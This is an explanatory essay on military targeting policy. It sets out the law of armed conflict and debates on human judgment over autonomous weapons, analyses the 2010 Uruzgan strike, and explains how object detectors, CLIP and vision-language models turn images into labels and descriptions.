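# Vision-language models and the division between machine perception and human judgment in targeting

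## Why do proposals give machines perception and humans judgment?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search sensor data for possible targets. Most proposals for governing this use assign perception to machines, which detect, locate and classify things in the data, and judgment to people, who work out what the scene means and decide whether to attack. These proposals took shape when image software could do little more than label a vehicle.

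A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. It is a type of foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and users apply to many tasks. A VLM can describe a whole scene, infer from the surroundings what the people in it are probably doing, and give reasons. That is part of the work the proposals reserve for people. Whether it weakens the case for the proposals depends on the reasons given for dividing the work this way, which vary more than the proposals' conclusions do.

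### A man beside a truck

Suppose a drone's camera shows a man on a farm road loading long, thin objects into a pickup truck. Detection software can draw boxes around the man and the truck, identify the type of truck, and give its coordinates and heading. A sharper image will usually reveal any mistakes in this output.

A sharper image does not help much with the rest of a targeting decision. Someone has to work out whether a man is a fighter or a farmer, whether he is preparing to fight or trying to surrender, and whether a truck serves an armed group now or only did so last week. Someone also has to ask who is in the house behind him, and whether stopping one truck justifies the harm a missile would do to them. The answers depend on behaviour, history, purpose and what else is happening in the war. The proposals leave this contextual reasoning to people.

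### The targeting cycle

US doctrine for targets that turn up during an operation breaks the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the truck case, an analyst or a program finds the truck in the video. Fixing it means establishing its position and identifying it as a possible target. A sensor then tracks it so that nobody loses it among other traffic. In the target step, the staff check the strike against the law and their rules of engagement, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and get a commander's approval. A crew then engages the target, and afterwards someone assesses what the strike hit and whether to repeat it.

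The proposals mostly leave the first three steps open to machines and keep the fourth for a person. (Identification sits awkwardly in this scheme, since it starts in the second step and nobody has really finished it until the fourth.)

Software can enter the targeting cycle as a decision-support system or as an autonomous weapon system. A decision-support system provides information or recommendations, and a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. Much of the diplomatic argument concerns autonomous weapons, but a VLM used to brief an officer is a decision-support system.

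### What the law asks of an attacker

Most of the questions in the fourth step come from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets this law, sets out the relevant rules in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition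 by its nature, while a pickup can meet it only by its use or purpose. A civilian vehicle requisitioned by an army to carry soldiers meets it only while the army uses it that way. In cases of doubt, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions presumes that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is a civilian object.

The same body of law protects people who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because they are surrendering, wounded or sick. Their status can change within seconds, and the signs of it are not standard. Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a sign of a wish to negotiate.

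Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The comparison is based on what can be expected at the time of the decision. It includes foreseeable indirect harm, such as harm caused by damage to a city's infrastructure, but excludes speculative advantage.

Precautions are duties of care before and during the attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate. That last duty means that judgment must continue after the approval, however the work is divided. If a child climbs into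 the truck while the missile crew is waiting, the earlier assessment no longer holds.

### The ICRC on contextual legal assessments

The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out "certain technical tasks", but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. It also asks them to judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

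Part of the ICRC's argument is that deciding whether a person is protected calls for "highly contextual legal assessments" of status, conduct, intent and causality. It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them, but if he means to help the other side, he is taking part in hostilities and an attacker may target him while he does so. The two thefts could look identical on camera. Similarly, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may produce similar sensor readings. A weapon built to strike utility trucks that soldiers have repurposed also carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. In the ICRC's view, nobody can reduce such assessments to numbers for a target profile, and only humans can reliably read the context.

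A separate argument is that the user of an autonomous weapon must assess its strikes in advance, because the user does not know, when activating it, exactly what will trigger a strike, or where or when. The assessment must cover every strike that might occur over the whole area and period of operation, which is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possibilities small. If a human must make the legal assessment, this argument would apply however well the weapon perceives its surroundings. The delay between activation and strike would matter much less if a machine's own assessment at the moment of the strike could count.

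Based on these arguments, the ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to target people. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature and in places without civilians, with limits on duration and area and a person able to intervene. The ICRC points out that most current autonomous weapons are already used in roughly this way, against missiles, radars and warships.

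The position paper explicitly excludes decision-support systems. An officer who approves a strike on the truck after reading a model's summary is not using an autonomous weapon as the ICRC defines it. The proposed treaty limits would therefore not apply to that officer, but the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still would.

### Sharkey on levels of control

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, starts from the weaknesses of human reasoning in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He relies on the psychologists' distinction between fast automatic reasoning and slow deliberation. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour whatever someone has just suggested, and ignore missing evidence. In one of his examples, which is close to the truck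 case, a human observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and quickly concludes that they are loading rifles. In another, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until the observer looks around and sees a wolf going after the man's goats.

He then grades five ways of sharing control by whether they leave room for deliberation. (An earlier chapter, Sharkey's *Staying in the loop* (2016), covers the same subject at length.)

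| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really can deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
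| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. This is surprising, because many people would picture human control as a person with a veto over every strike. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators working at level 3 became significantly less accurate. At level 4 the attack goes ahead unless someone objects, which reverses the legal presumption in favour of civilians. He gives the US Patriot system as an example of the errors that fast vetoes produce. It shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

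Even level 2 worries him if the program ranks its list, since a hurried operator will tend to take the top entry. He says meaningful control requires a commander to be fully aware of the target area at the time of the specific attack, take an active part in the attack, have enough time to think about necessity and likely harm, and have a quick way to stop. A person who only approves the machine's reading of the truck has not exercised control by that standard.

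Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopt the five levels with small changes and propose if-then rules for deciding which level is required. The "if" part of each rule describes the mission, the place and the task, and the "then" part sets how much human control the law should require for that use.

### Scharre on combining human and machine strengths

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, approaches the question in terms of military effectiveness. *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (Scharre, 2015) takes as its model advanced chess, which Garry Kasparov founded after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue. In advanced chess a human player consults a chess program, and according to Scharre these "centaur" teams played better than either humans or machines alone. He wants armed forces to copy this arrangement, with machines handling tasks that need speed, precision or repetition in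 fairly structured settings.

Centaur systems include a human because machine intelligence is "brittle". A system can beat people at a narrow task and then fail badly in circumstances its programmers did not provide for. People can adapt and cope with ambiguity, so decisions that need judgment or creativity are unsuitable for autonomous systems. Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea for How We Can Avoid a Robopocalypse* summarises the human's roles in the official's scheme as fail-safe, moral compass and overseer. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) still describes centaur warfighting as machine precision combined with human situational awareness.

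But Scharre attached a condition that people who repeat the formula tend to drop. He wrote that autonomous systems would keep their significant limitations "barring major advances" in computing methods meant to work like the brain. One of his two examples of such methods is neural networks, which include VLMs. He also expected the right division of tasks to keep changing as machines improved. Elsewhere in the article, however, he states without any condition that combat will always require human judgment.

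### Directive 3000.09

Scharre also led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to his interview with 80,000 Hours. The Pentagon issued that policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Both editions require designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Saxon (2014) used that phrase in the full title of *A human touch*, and it has been the centre of argument about the directive ever since.

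Neither edition specifies what level of judgment is appropriate, and neither bans autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve certain designs before development and again before fielding. A commander might exercise the judgment at the moment of the strike, as Sharkey wants, or much earlier, when choosing the weapon, the area and the kind of target. The timing matters a great deal for the man beside the truck, because a commander who made a judgment about trucks in general hours earlier may not have considered him.

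### The UN talks

The international discussion takes place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and mines. In 2023, its member states told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding, according to the group's chair (United Nations, 2026).

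The GGE on LAWS, in its *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally settled on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft of 18 December 2025 treats this as necessary to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Under the draft, states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. States should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and be able to deactivate the weapon in time. The draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, so it excludes systems that advise a human decision-maker, as does the ICRC's treaty proposal.

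Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair moved the phrase from the part of the draft restating existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), objected that the draft still did not explicitly ban weapons that inherently lack such control. It also wanted negotiators to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use.

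The wording has since changed. In another United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate preferred an earlier formula but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. A bigger disagreement is over legal force. Russia and the United States, among others, hold that existing law is enough and oppose a new binding instrument, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint.

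The convention's 128 states parties discussed the matter in Geneva in November 2026. They failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), but they agreed to keep talking. CNA attributed the diluted result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A few days later, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged the UN Security Council not to let any weapon or technology put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). As of December 2026, the talks have produced a widely shared phrase about human judgment but no treaty that contains it.

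### Three premises

Three claims underlie these texts, and they are easy to confuse because each seems to support keeping a person in charge of the truck decision.

The capacity premise is that machines cannot read context well enough to judge targets. Scharre's argument from brittleness depends on it almost entirely, and in his remark about neural networks he effectively admits that it could stop being true. The ICRC depends on it for its claims about surrender, wounds and ambiguous gestures, where it usually has in mind a weapon that matches sensor readings to a fixed profile. The UN draft depends on it less, but saying that human judgment is needed *to ensure* compliance with the law implies that machines alone would not ensure it.

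The principled premise is that a person should make the judgment however capable machines become. The ICRC also holds this premise, since it reads the law as addressing human beings, who remain accountable and cannot delegate the determination to a machine process. Its argument about timing depends on the premise too. The ICRC's earlier report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, adds moral grounds based on human agency, dignity and responsibility. The UN draft includes a version of the premise, stating that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Sharkey seems to hold it, since he rejects level 5 simply because the weapon selects and attacks by itself, and offers no evidence there about how well it might do so. Scharre's unconditional sentence about human judgment in combat suggests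 that he holds it too, though his supporting reasons are about capacity. Directive 3000.09 is hard to place because its requirement of "appropriate" judgment would suit both someone who thinks machines are not yet good enough and someone who thinks the decision belongs to people regardless.

The last premise, separability, is that perceiving a target and judging it are distinct steps that different agents can take. Scharre's centaur depends on it, as does the ICRC's distinction between "certain technical tasks" and the legal determination. Sharkey's level 2 also depends on it, because the person chooses from a list that a program has drawn up. His level 1 does not, because the person takes in the whole situation directly. His objection to level 3 is in effect that the program's selection influences the person's judgment. The UN draft and the directive depend on the premise whenever the commander's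 knowledge of the target comes through a machine. Apart from Sharkey's warnings about bias, these texts mostly assume the premise and give little argument for it.

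## Is there a clear line between perceiving a target and judging it?

Whether perception can be separated from judgment can be tested without any software, because armed forces already divide this work between people. Analysts watch video and report what they see, and a commander elsewhere decides what to do about it. If the two can be cleanly separated, they should be separate in this arrangement. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether they can be separated even within one person's mind.

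### Theory-laden observation

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher N. R. Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho believes that the sun circles the earth, and Kepler believes that the earth turns. The same light reaches their eyes and both would draw the same sketch, but Hanson held that they see different things. Tycho sees the sun climb, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun. Hanson called observation "theory-laden" because, in his view, what people see already depends on the concepts they bring, and they do not first take in neutral shapes and then interpret them.

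Thomas Kuhn supported a similar view in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) with an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman. They had shown people playing cards for a fraction of a second, including impossible ones such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, most viewers confidently named an ordinary card. They noticed something was wrong only when they had longer to look, and a few never worked out what it was.

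If Hanson is right, it is doubtful that perceiving a target can be separated from judging it. An analyst who expects insurgents will tend to see them, and will have no neutral report to pass on.

Jerry Fodor's reply in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) relies on visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer measures them. If beliefs shaped seeing, the lines should look equal once the viewer knows they are. Fodor concluded that the visual system works largely on its own information, with little access to what the viewer believes. On this view, Tycho and Kepler would see the same dawn but disagree about it.

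In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), Zenon Pylyshyn argued that beliefs cannot affect "early vision", the stage that works out shapes, surfaces, depth and motion. They can act before that stage, by directing attention, and after it, when the viewer recognises a shape as a particular thing, such as a long thin shape as a rifle.

In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed the experiments that seemed to show beliefs and desires changing what people see, and found none convincing. One well-known finding was that hills look steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack. But the effect disappeared when experimenters gave people a cover story for the backpack, so the original volunteers had probably guessed the purpose of the study and adjusted their answers. Firestone and Scholl also complained that many experiments presented as measuring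 perception had measured judgment instead. Many psychologists disagreed in print.

Ned Block argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that there is a real border between perception and thought, even though thought sometimes influences perception. He says the two differ in format. Perception represents things roughly as a picture does, without concepts, while thought uses concepts to make claims that can be true or false. Part of his evidence is adaptation, the effect that makes the rocks beside a waterfall seem to drift upwards after someone stares at the water. People also adapt to facial expressions, which suggests that perception sorts some things into categories before thought gets involved.

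Those who defend a border between perception and judgment are probably right about early vision. This gives the separability premise only limited support, because a commander receives an analyst's words rather than the output of early vision. To type "rifle" or "child" into a chat window, the analyst must recognise a shape and choose a name for it, and even Pylyshyn accepts that beliefs can influence that step.

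### From "tracked vehicle" to "directly participating in hostilities"

Some names need much more interpretation than others. The labels below run from the least to the most.

| Label | What the observer needs besides the image | What follows in law if the label is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracked vehicle | Knowing what tracks look like | Nothing, since bulldozers have tracks |
| Tank | Knowing types of vehicle, and whose it is | An enemy tank is military by nature, though attacking it must still bring a definite advantage |
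| Combatant | Evidence that the person belongs to a party's armed forces | An attacker may target the person, unless he is *hors de combat* |
| Surrendering | A reading of what the person intends by a gesture | Nobody may attack the person |
| Directly participating in hostilities | Knowledge of what the act will lead to and which side it is meant to help | A civilian loses protection while the act lasts |

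Calling someone a "combatant" goes beyond description to judgment. The word names a legal status, and whoever applies it has already decided that an attacker may, in general, kill this person. The law grants combatant status only in wars between states, but soldiers use the word much more loosely. A uniform makes the decision easy, but without one, the image may contain very little relevant evidence.

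The last label, direct participation in hostilities, requires the most judgment. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act qualifies if it is likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to support one side against another. A camera may give some evidence about the harm, but it can hardly show which side someone means to help.

Perception can settle much more of the legal question for objects than for people. Once an observer has correctly identified an enemy tank, the question of distinction is mostly answered, although proportionality and precautions must still be considered. This helps explain the ICRC's proposal to allow autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, since recognising such an object is nearly the same as classifying it in law. Seeing a man in ordinary clothes beside a pickup, by contrast, does very little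 to establish his legal status.

A table like this also makes the labels look more stable than they are. US forces in Afghanistan commonly used the term "military-aged male", or MAM. The term gives only a person's sex and approximate age, which would put it near the top of the table, but in practice people used it like the labels much lower down.

### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters destroyed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, whom US forces had mistaken for insurgents, and the attack killed up to 23 and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Holder's *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (2021) reports that village elders gave a death toll of 23 and US military investigators gave 15 or 16, while Type Investigations (2013) puts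 the number as high as 27.

The case is unusually well documented. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reproduces the military's record of the radio traffic and cockpit talk, which the Los Angeles Times obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the US Army fills about 2,000 pages and includes interviews with nearly everyone involved. The geographer Derek Gregory uses those pages to reconstruct the morning in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations.

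A US special forces team was searching the village of Khod, and intercepted calls suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack the team. The crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles a few miles to the north. At 04:55 the team's air controller told the crew that the vehicles were "bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough to engage. Holder points out that nothing connected the vehicles to the calls except that they were in the same area. According to Type Investigations, investigators later established that the callers spoke Pashto and the passengers spoke Dari.

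A Predator drone crew in Nevada watched the vehicles on video from about 05:10 until the strike at about 08:46. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed their observations to the crew. The pilot then radioed the air controller in Khod, who stood beside the ground force commander. The commander therefore usually learned what the video showed after several people in turn had put it into their own words.

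The controller sent for the Predator to see whether it could "PID" (positively identify) weapons. The rules of engagement defined positive identification as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target, which is a legal conclusion. According to Holder, the people involved mostly used the term for spotting objects, and McHale criticised them for it. Spotting a rifle thus came to count as identifying a lawful target. It was also hard for the search to rule weapons out. When the infrared camera showed cold patches on the men's chests, the pilot said that such men wrap their weapons in their clothes so that nobody can identify them. The crew eventually reported three rifles, and the screeners had agreed with some of these sightings. Troops who searched the wreckage found no weapons.

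At 05:36 the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The pilot complained that they had not written "possible child", then radioed the controller about "two possible children". At 07:38 he relayed a count of 21 military-aged males, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator, who worked the camera, guessed about 12 years old, and the pilot said early teens. The screeners accepted "adolescents", then reduced the number to one. The controller replied that a child of 12 or 13 with a weapon is just as dangerous. Holder observes that nothing on the ground changed during this exchange, which took about two minutes. The pilot later briefed the helicopter crews. In the words quoted by Type Investigations, he listed about 21 military-aged males and about three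 rifles, and did not mention children.

*Direction.* Shortly before 07:00, after two jets had flown over, the vehicles turned west. At 07:10 the main screener judged that they were leaving the area. She told the crew this and said the vehicles were too far from US forces to be flanking them. A crew member answered that it was too soon to tell, and the pilot never passed her view to the controller, according to Gregory. The ground commander came to believe that the vehicles were completing an encirclement, but they had moved much further away. One of McHale's investigators put them about 5.5 km from Khod at the start and 15 km away (21 km according to Holder) when the helicopters fired. The commander thought they could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots estimated about three hours.

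A colonel watching the Predator's video at Bagram Air Field also believed that the vehicles were closing on Khod, and he pressed for a strike. He had overlooked an icon in the corner of the screen that showed their heading. So someone who expected an attack got even the direction of travel wrong, though it seems purely a matter of perception.

Other people drew the opposite conclusion from the same video. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at Kandahar, reached the operations centre shortly after 08:00 and asked for the straight-line distance to the team, which a colleague measured as 12.8 km. He advised that he saw no hostile act or hostile intent. He reasoned that if the screeners could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child must be quite young. His superiors agreed to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles. The ground commander did not know about this plan and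 ordered the attack. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed people in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women wear.

McHale wrote that everyone involved had assumed that all adult males, and even teenagers old enough to fight, were legitimate targets. He recommended banning the term "military-aged male" because it implied this, and General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, agreed. The Army later warned against such "leading language" in a handbook and gave "flanking" as another example. Poorly functioning command posts were also to blame, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, because they failed to give the commander evidence that the vehicles were no threat. McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

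Holder argues that the crew settled on a strike early and then worked to meet the rules' requirements for it, reading each ambiguous image in whatever way kept the strike lawful. He does not accuse them of knowingly passing off children as fighters. He admits that this is a single case with no comparable record, so it cannot show how often crews interpret images this way. The case does show that it can happen over more than three hours, with several trained observers watching. According to Holder, McHale found no evidence that the strike broke the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement. Yet McHale also concluded, in a passage that Type Investigations quotes, that the commands had enough information to see that the vehicles posed no imminent threat.

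The sensor operator and the screeners may well have seen the same small figure, so this case doesn't require Hanson's strong claim about seeing. Belief had an effect at the two points where Pylyshyn says it can. The request to look for weapons directed the crew's attention, and the expectation of an attack influenced what they called the things they found.

### Suchman on accuracy

Advocates of automation could reply that a better observer would have prevented the strike. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thinks this reply confuses how reliably a weapon hits the target someone has designated with how reliably anyone can tell who is a legitimate target (*Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, 2020). Armed forces point to improvements in the first kind of accuracy as if they were improvements in the second.

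Her main example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon announced in April 2017 to label objects in drone video automatically. Its developers trained the software on 150,000 images that people had sorted by hand into 38 categories. Suchman asks how those people drew the categories, and what makes something an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from press coverage of the project. A detector can only be accurate relative to categories like these. A program that found every male over fifteen in the Uruzgan vehicles without error would still have reinforced the assumption that they were fighters, which led to their deaths.

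She also cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for US drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the Bureau's data identify 52 as high-profile targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. The remaining 2,565, about 77%, appear only as "other". They were not necessarily civilians, but data in which three quarters of the dead have no established status cannot support a claim that the strikes distinguished well between fighters and civilians.

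Suchman goes further and says the problem has no technological solution, but the Uruzgan record gives this claim less support. She quotes the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, who doubts that sharper vision would prevent mistakes when observers already feel that the people on the screen are dangerous. The helicopter crews felt this, but they stopped shooting when they could see the clothes. A clear report of women and children four hours earlier, or even one hour earlier, might well have saved everyone in the vehicles. Better perception would have helped if the report had reached the commander intact.

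Part of her case also depends on the technology of the time. She calls it indefensible to think that the situations of irregular war could be specified algorithmically, which is a fair objection to software with 38 categories but applies less directly to a model without a fixed list. In a later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, she adds that generative AI makes both the origin of the data and the reliability of the output hard to check. Further testing could ease or worsen that worry about evidence, but it would not refute her point about categories, because someone still has to decide what counts as a threat.

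### How much of the line is left

The difference between describing and judging is real, but it is one of degree. A second observer or another sensor can check distance, heading, the number of people and the size of the smallest person without any information about the purpose of the check. In Uruzgan, several available facts of this kind were reasons not to strike. Keeping them separate from words like "flanking" and sending the screeners' messages to the commander unedited would have helped a great deal.

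The line is much weaker as a boundary where one agent can stop and another can take over. The people who judged had already told the people who watched what to look for. The watchers then sent back labels that contained part of the verdict, and the commander could do little to remove it. He would have the same problem whether a person or a program had chosen the labels. Researchers can test experimentally how far a model's perception separates from its reasoning, but facts about perception don't settle the moral question of whether a human ought to give the verdict.

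Dividing the work between an observer and an officer is safest when the observer describes what is visible with as little interpretation as possible. If the observer reports that a man is loading long, thin objects into a truck, the officer can still consider whether they are rifles or rakes. If the observer reports that the man is loading rifles, the observer has already made part of the officer's decision.

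## How does a vision-language model turn an image into an account of a scene?

Whether software reports "long, thin objects" or "rifles" depends partly on where its words come from. A conventional detector can use only the labels that engineers chose before training it. A VLM writes its own sentences, drawing on its training data, which includes much text unrelated to the picture.

### Detectors with a fixed list

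An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label and a score between 0 and 1. To build one, developers have people draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and label each box from a list of classes. They then train the network until its boxes and labels agree with the human ones. The trained network scores each region that might contain an object against the classes on the list, and the software shows the boxes whose scores exceed a threshold.

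*YOLOE-26* (2026) describes the YOLO family of detectors as the standard choice for real-time detection on limited hardware, which presumably includes small drones. It says their main constraint is that their list of object categories is fixed in training. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) points out that such detectors do badly on objects outside the list and must be retrained for each new category. Project Maven's 38 categories were a list of this kind.

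This rigidity is useful because an output such as "Pickup truck, 0.87" contains no more interpretation than people put into the list of classes and the labelled examples. Testers can also count the detector's errors for every class before anyone relies on it.

### Matching pictures with words

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), a paper from OpenAI, described a way to do without the list. The researchers collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and used these pairs to train a model named CLIP, which consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a sequence of numbers, and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length.

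Training takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. It then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score high and the N² − N false ones score low. This is contrastive training, since the model learns which text belongs to a picture by comparing it with texts that don't. If s_ij is the similarity of image i and text j, the quantity that training minimises is

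L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ ln( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ) + ln( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ) ]

One logarithm measures how well the model picks the right text for image i, and the other how well it picks the right image for text i. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count.

To classify a new picture, a user writes some candidate labels. The text encoder turns them into vectors, and a formula known as the softmax converts their similarities with the picture into shares that add up to 100%:

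p_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

Here is an example with invented numbers, at a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that Radford and colleagues allowed.

| Label | Similarity with the picture | Share with three labels | Share without "tractor" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tractor | 0.31 | about 95% | not offered |
| tank | 0.28 | about 5% | 99.8% |
| bus | 0.22 | about 0% | 0.2% |

Dividing by 0.01 turns the gap of 0.03 between "tractor" and "tank" into a gap of 3, and e³ is about 20, so "tractor" gets about twenty times the share of "tank". If the user deletes "tractor", "tank" competes only with "bus" and gets 99.8%, even though the picture and its similarity with "tank" haven't changed. The 99.8% therefore means "tank rather than bus", not that the thing is almost certainly a tank, but an officer who sees only the score can't know that.

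Radford and colleagues had CLIP sort 10,000 photographs of faces using labels that included "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person" and "animal". It put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine under a crime-related or non-human label. When the researchers added the label "child", the figure fell to 4.3%. A list that contained "military-aged male" but not "child" would make the same kind of mistake more likely.

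In another test, CLIP had to choose from at least six captions for each of 515 images from surveillance cameras, and it chose correctly 91.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.1% when the choices also included a caption that was nearly right, such as one with a red car in place of a white one.

Some later systems score each label separately, which removes the effect of the softmax. But a user who asks only about tanks will still get some tank score for a tractor, and will have to decide what score is high enough to count as a tank.

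### Finding whatever a user describes

CLIP compares text with a whole picture, whereas an open-vocabulary detector compares it with parts of the picture, so a user can type a description and get boxes around the parts that match. In *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an influential early design, one network extracts features from the image and another from the text, and further layers update each set of features using the other. The detector then compares more than 10,000 image features with the words and keeps the 900 that best match any of them. A final stage refines these into boxes and labels each with a phrase from the user's text.

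So the user's words affect both where the detector searches and how it labels what it finds. The request to look for weapons had a similar effect on the crew in Uruzgan. Given a description of one particular object, such as "the man left of the truck", Grounding DINO returns the highest-scoring box, even if nothing in the picture fits the description.

Current detectors offer several ways to specify a target. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) lists text prompts, example images, and a prompt-free mode in which a language model can name objects freely. *T-Rex-Omni* warns that text prompts work poorly for objects that look alike and for rare objects with few captioned pictures, a group that may well include much military equipment.

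*SAM 3* (2025) presents a model from Meta that outlines every instance of a concept but does not support complex queries or descriptions that single out one object. *SAM3-I* (2025) describes two ways to handle them. In the first, a multimodal language model turns a long instruction into short noun phrases for SAM 3, and another checks the results. In the second, SAM3-I itself processes the whole instruction in one pass.

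### From pixels to sentences

All these detectors return locations. A VLM returns text, and Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, summarise how it does so in one line:

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

In a vision-language model, one component turns the image into vectors and another does the same for the user's prompt. A language model then takes both sets of vectors and writes the answer.

Suppose the image shows the man beside the truck and the prompt is "What is the man doing?" The image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each into a vector. Its layers then combine information across patches, so the vector for part of a long, thin object can also reflect the hand that holds it. The encoder in Qwen3-VL, a widely used open model, is SigLIP-2, a later relative of CLIP (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

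Next, a small network called the projector converts the encoder's output into vectors of the length the language model uses. In Qwen3-VL, it also merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector. The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives the general rule that merging blocks of s by s patches turns N_p patches into N_p/s² vectors. For example, with two-by-two blocks, an image 1,024 pixels square, cut into 16-pixel patches, goes from 4,096 patches to 1,024 vectors. Each vector covers 32 by 32 pixels, which in a wide drone shot could contain the man and everything he is carrying.

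The projected vectors then enter the language model alongside the words of the prompt. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing the previous Qwen model, explains that they enter in the same way as the vector for any other token (a word or piece of a word). The language model processes them together using attention, which lets each position in the sequence gather information from other positions. Here the vectors for "man" and "doing" can gather information from the part of the image that shows the man's arms.

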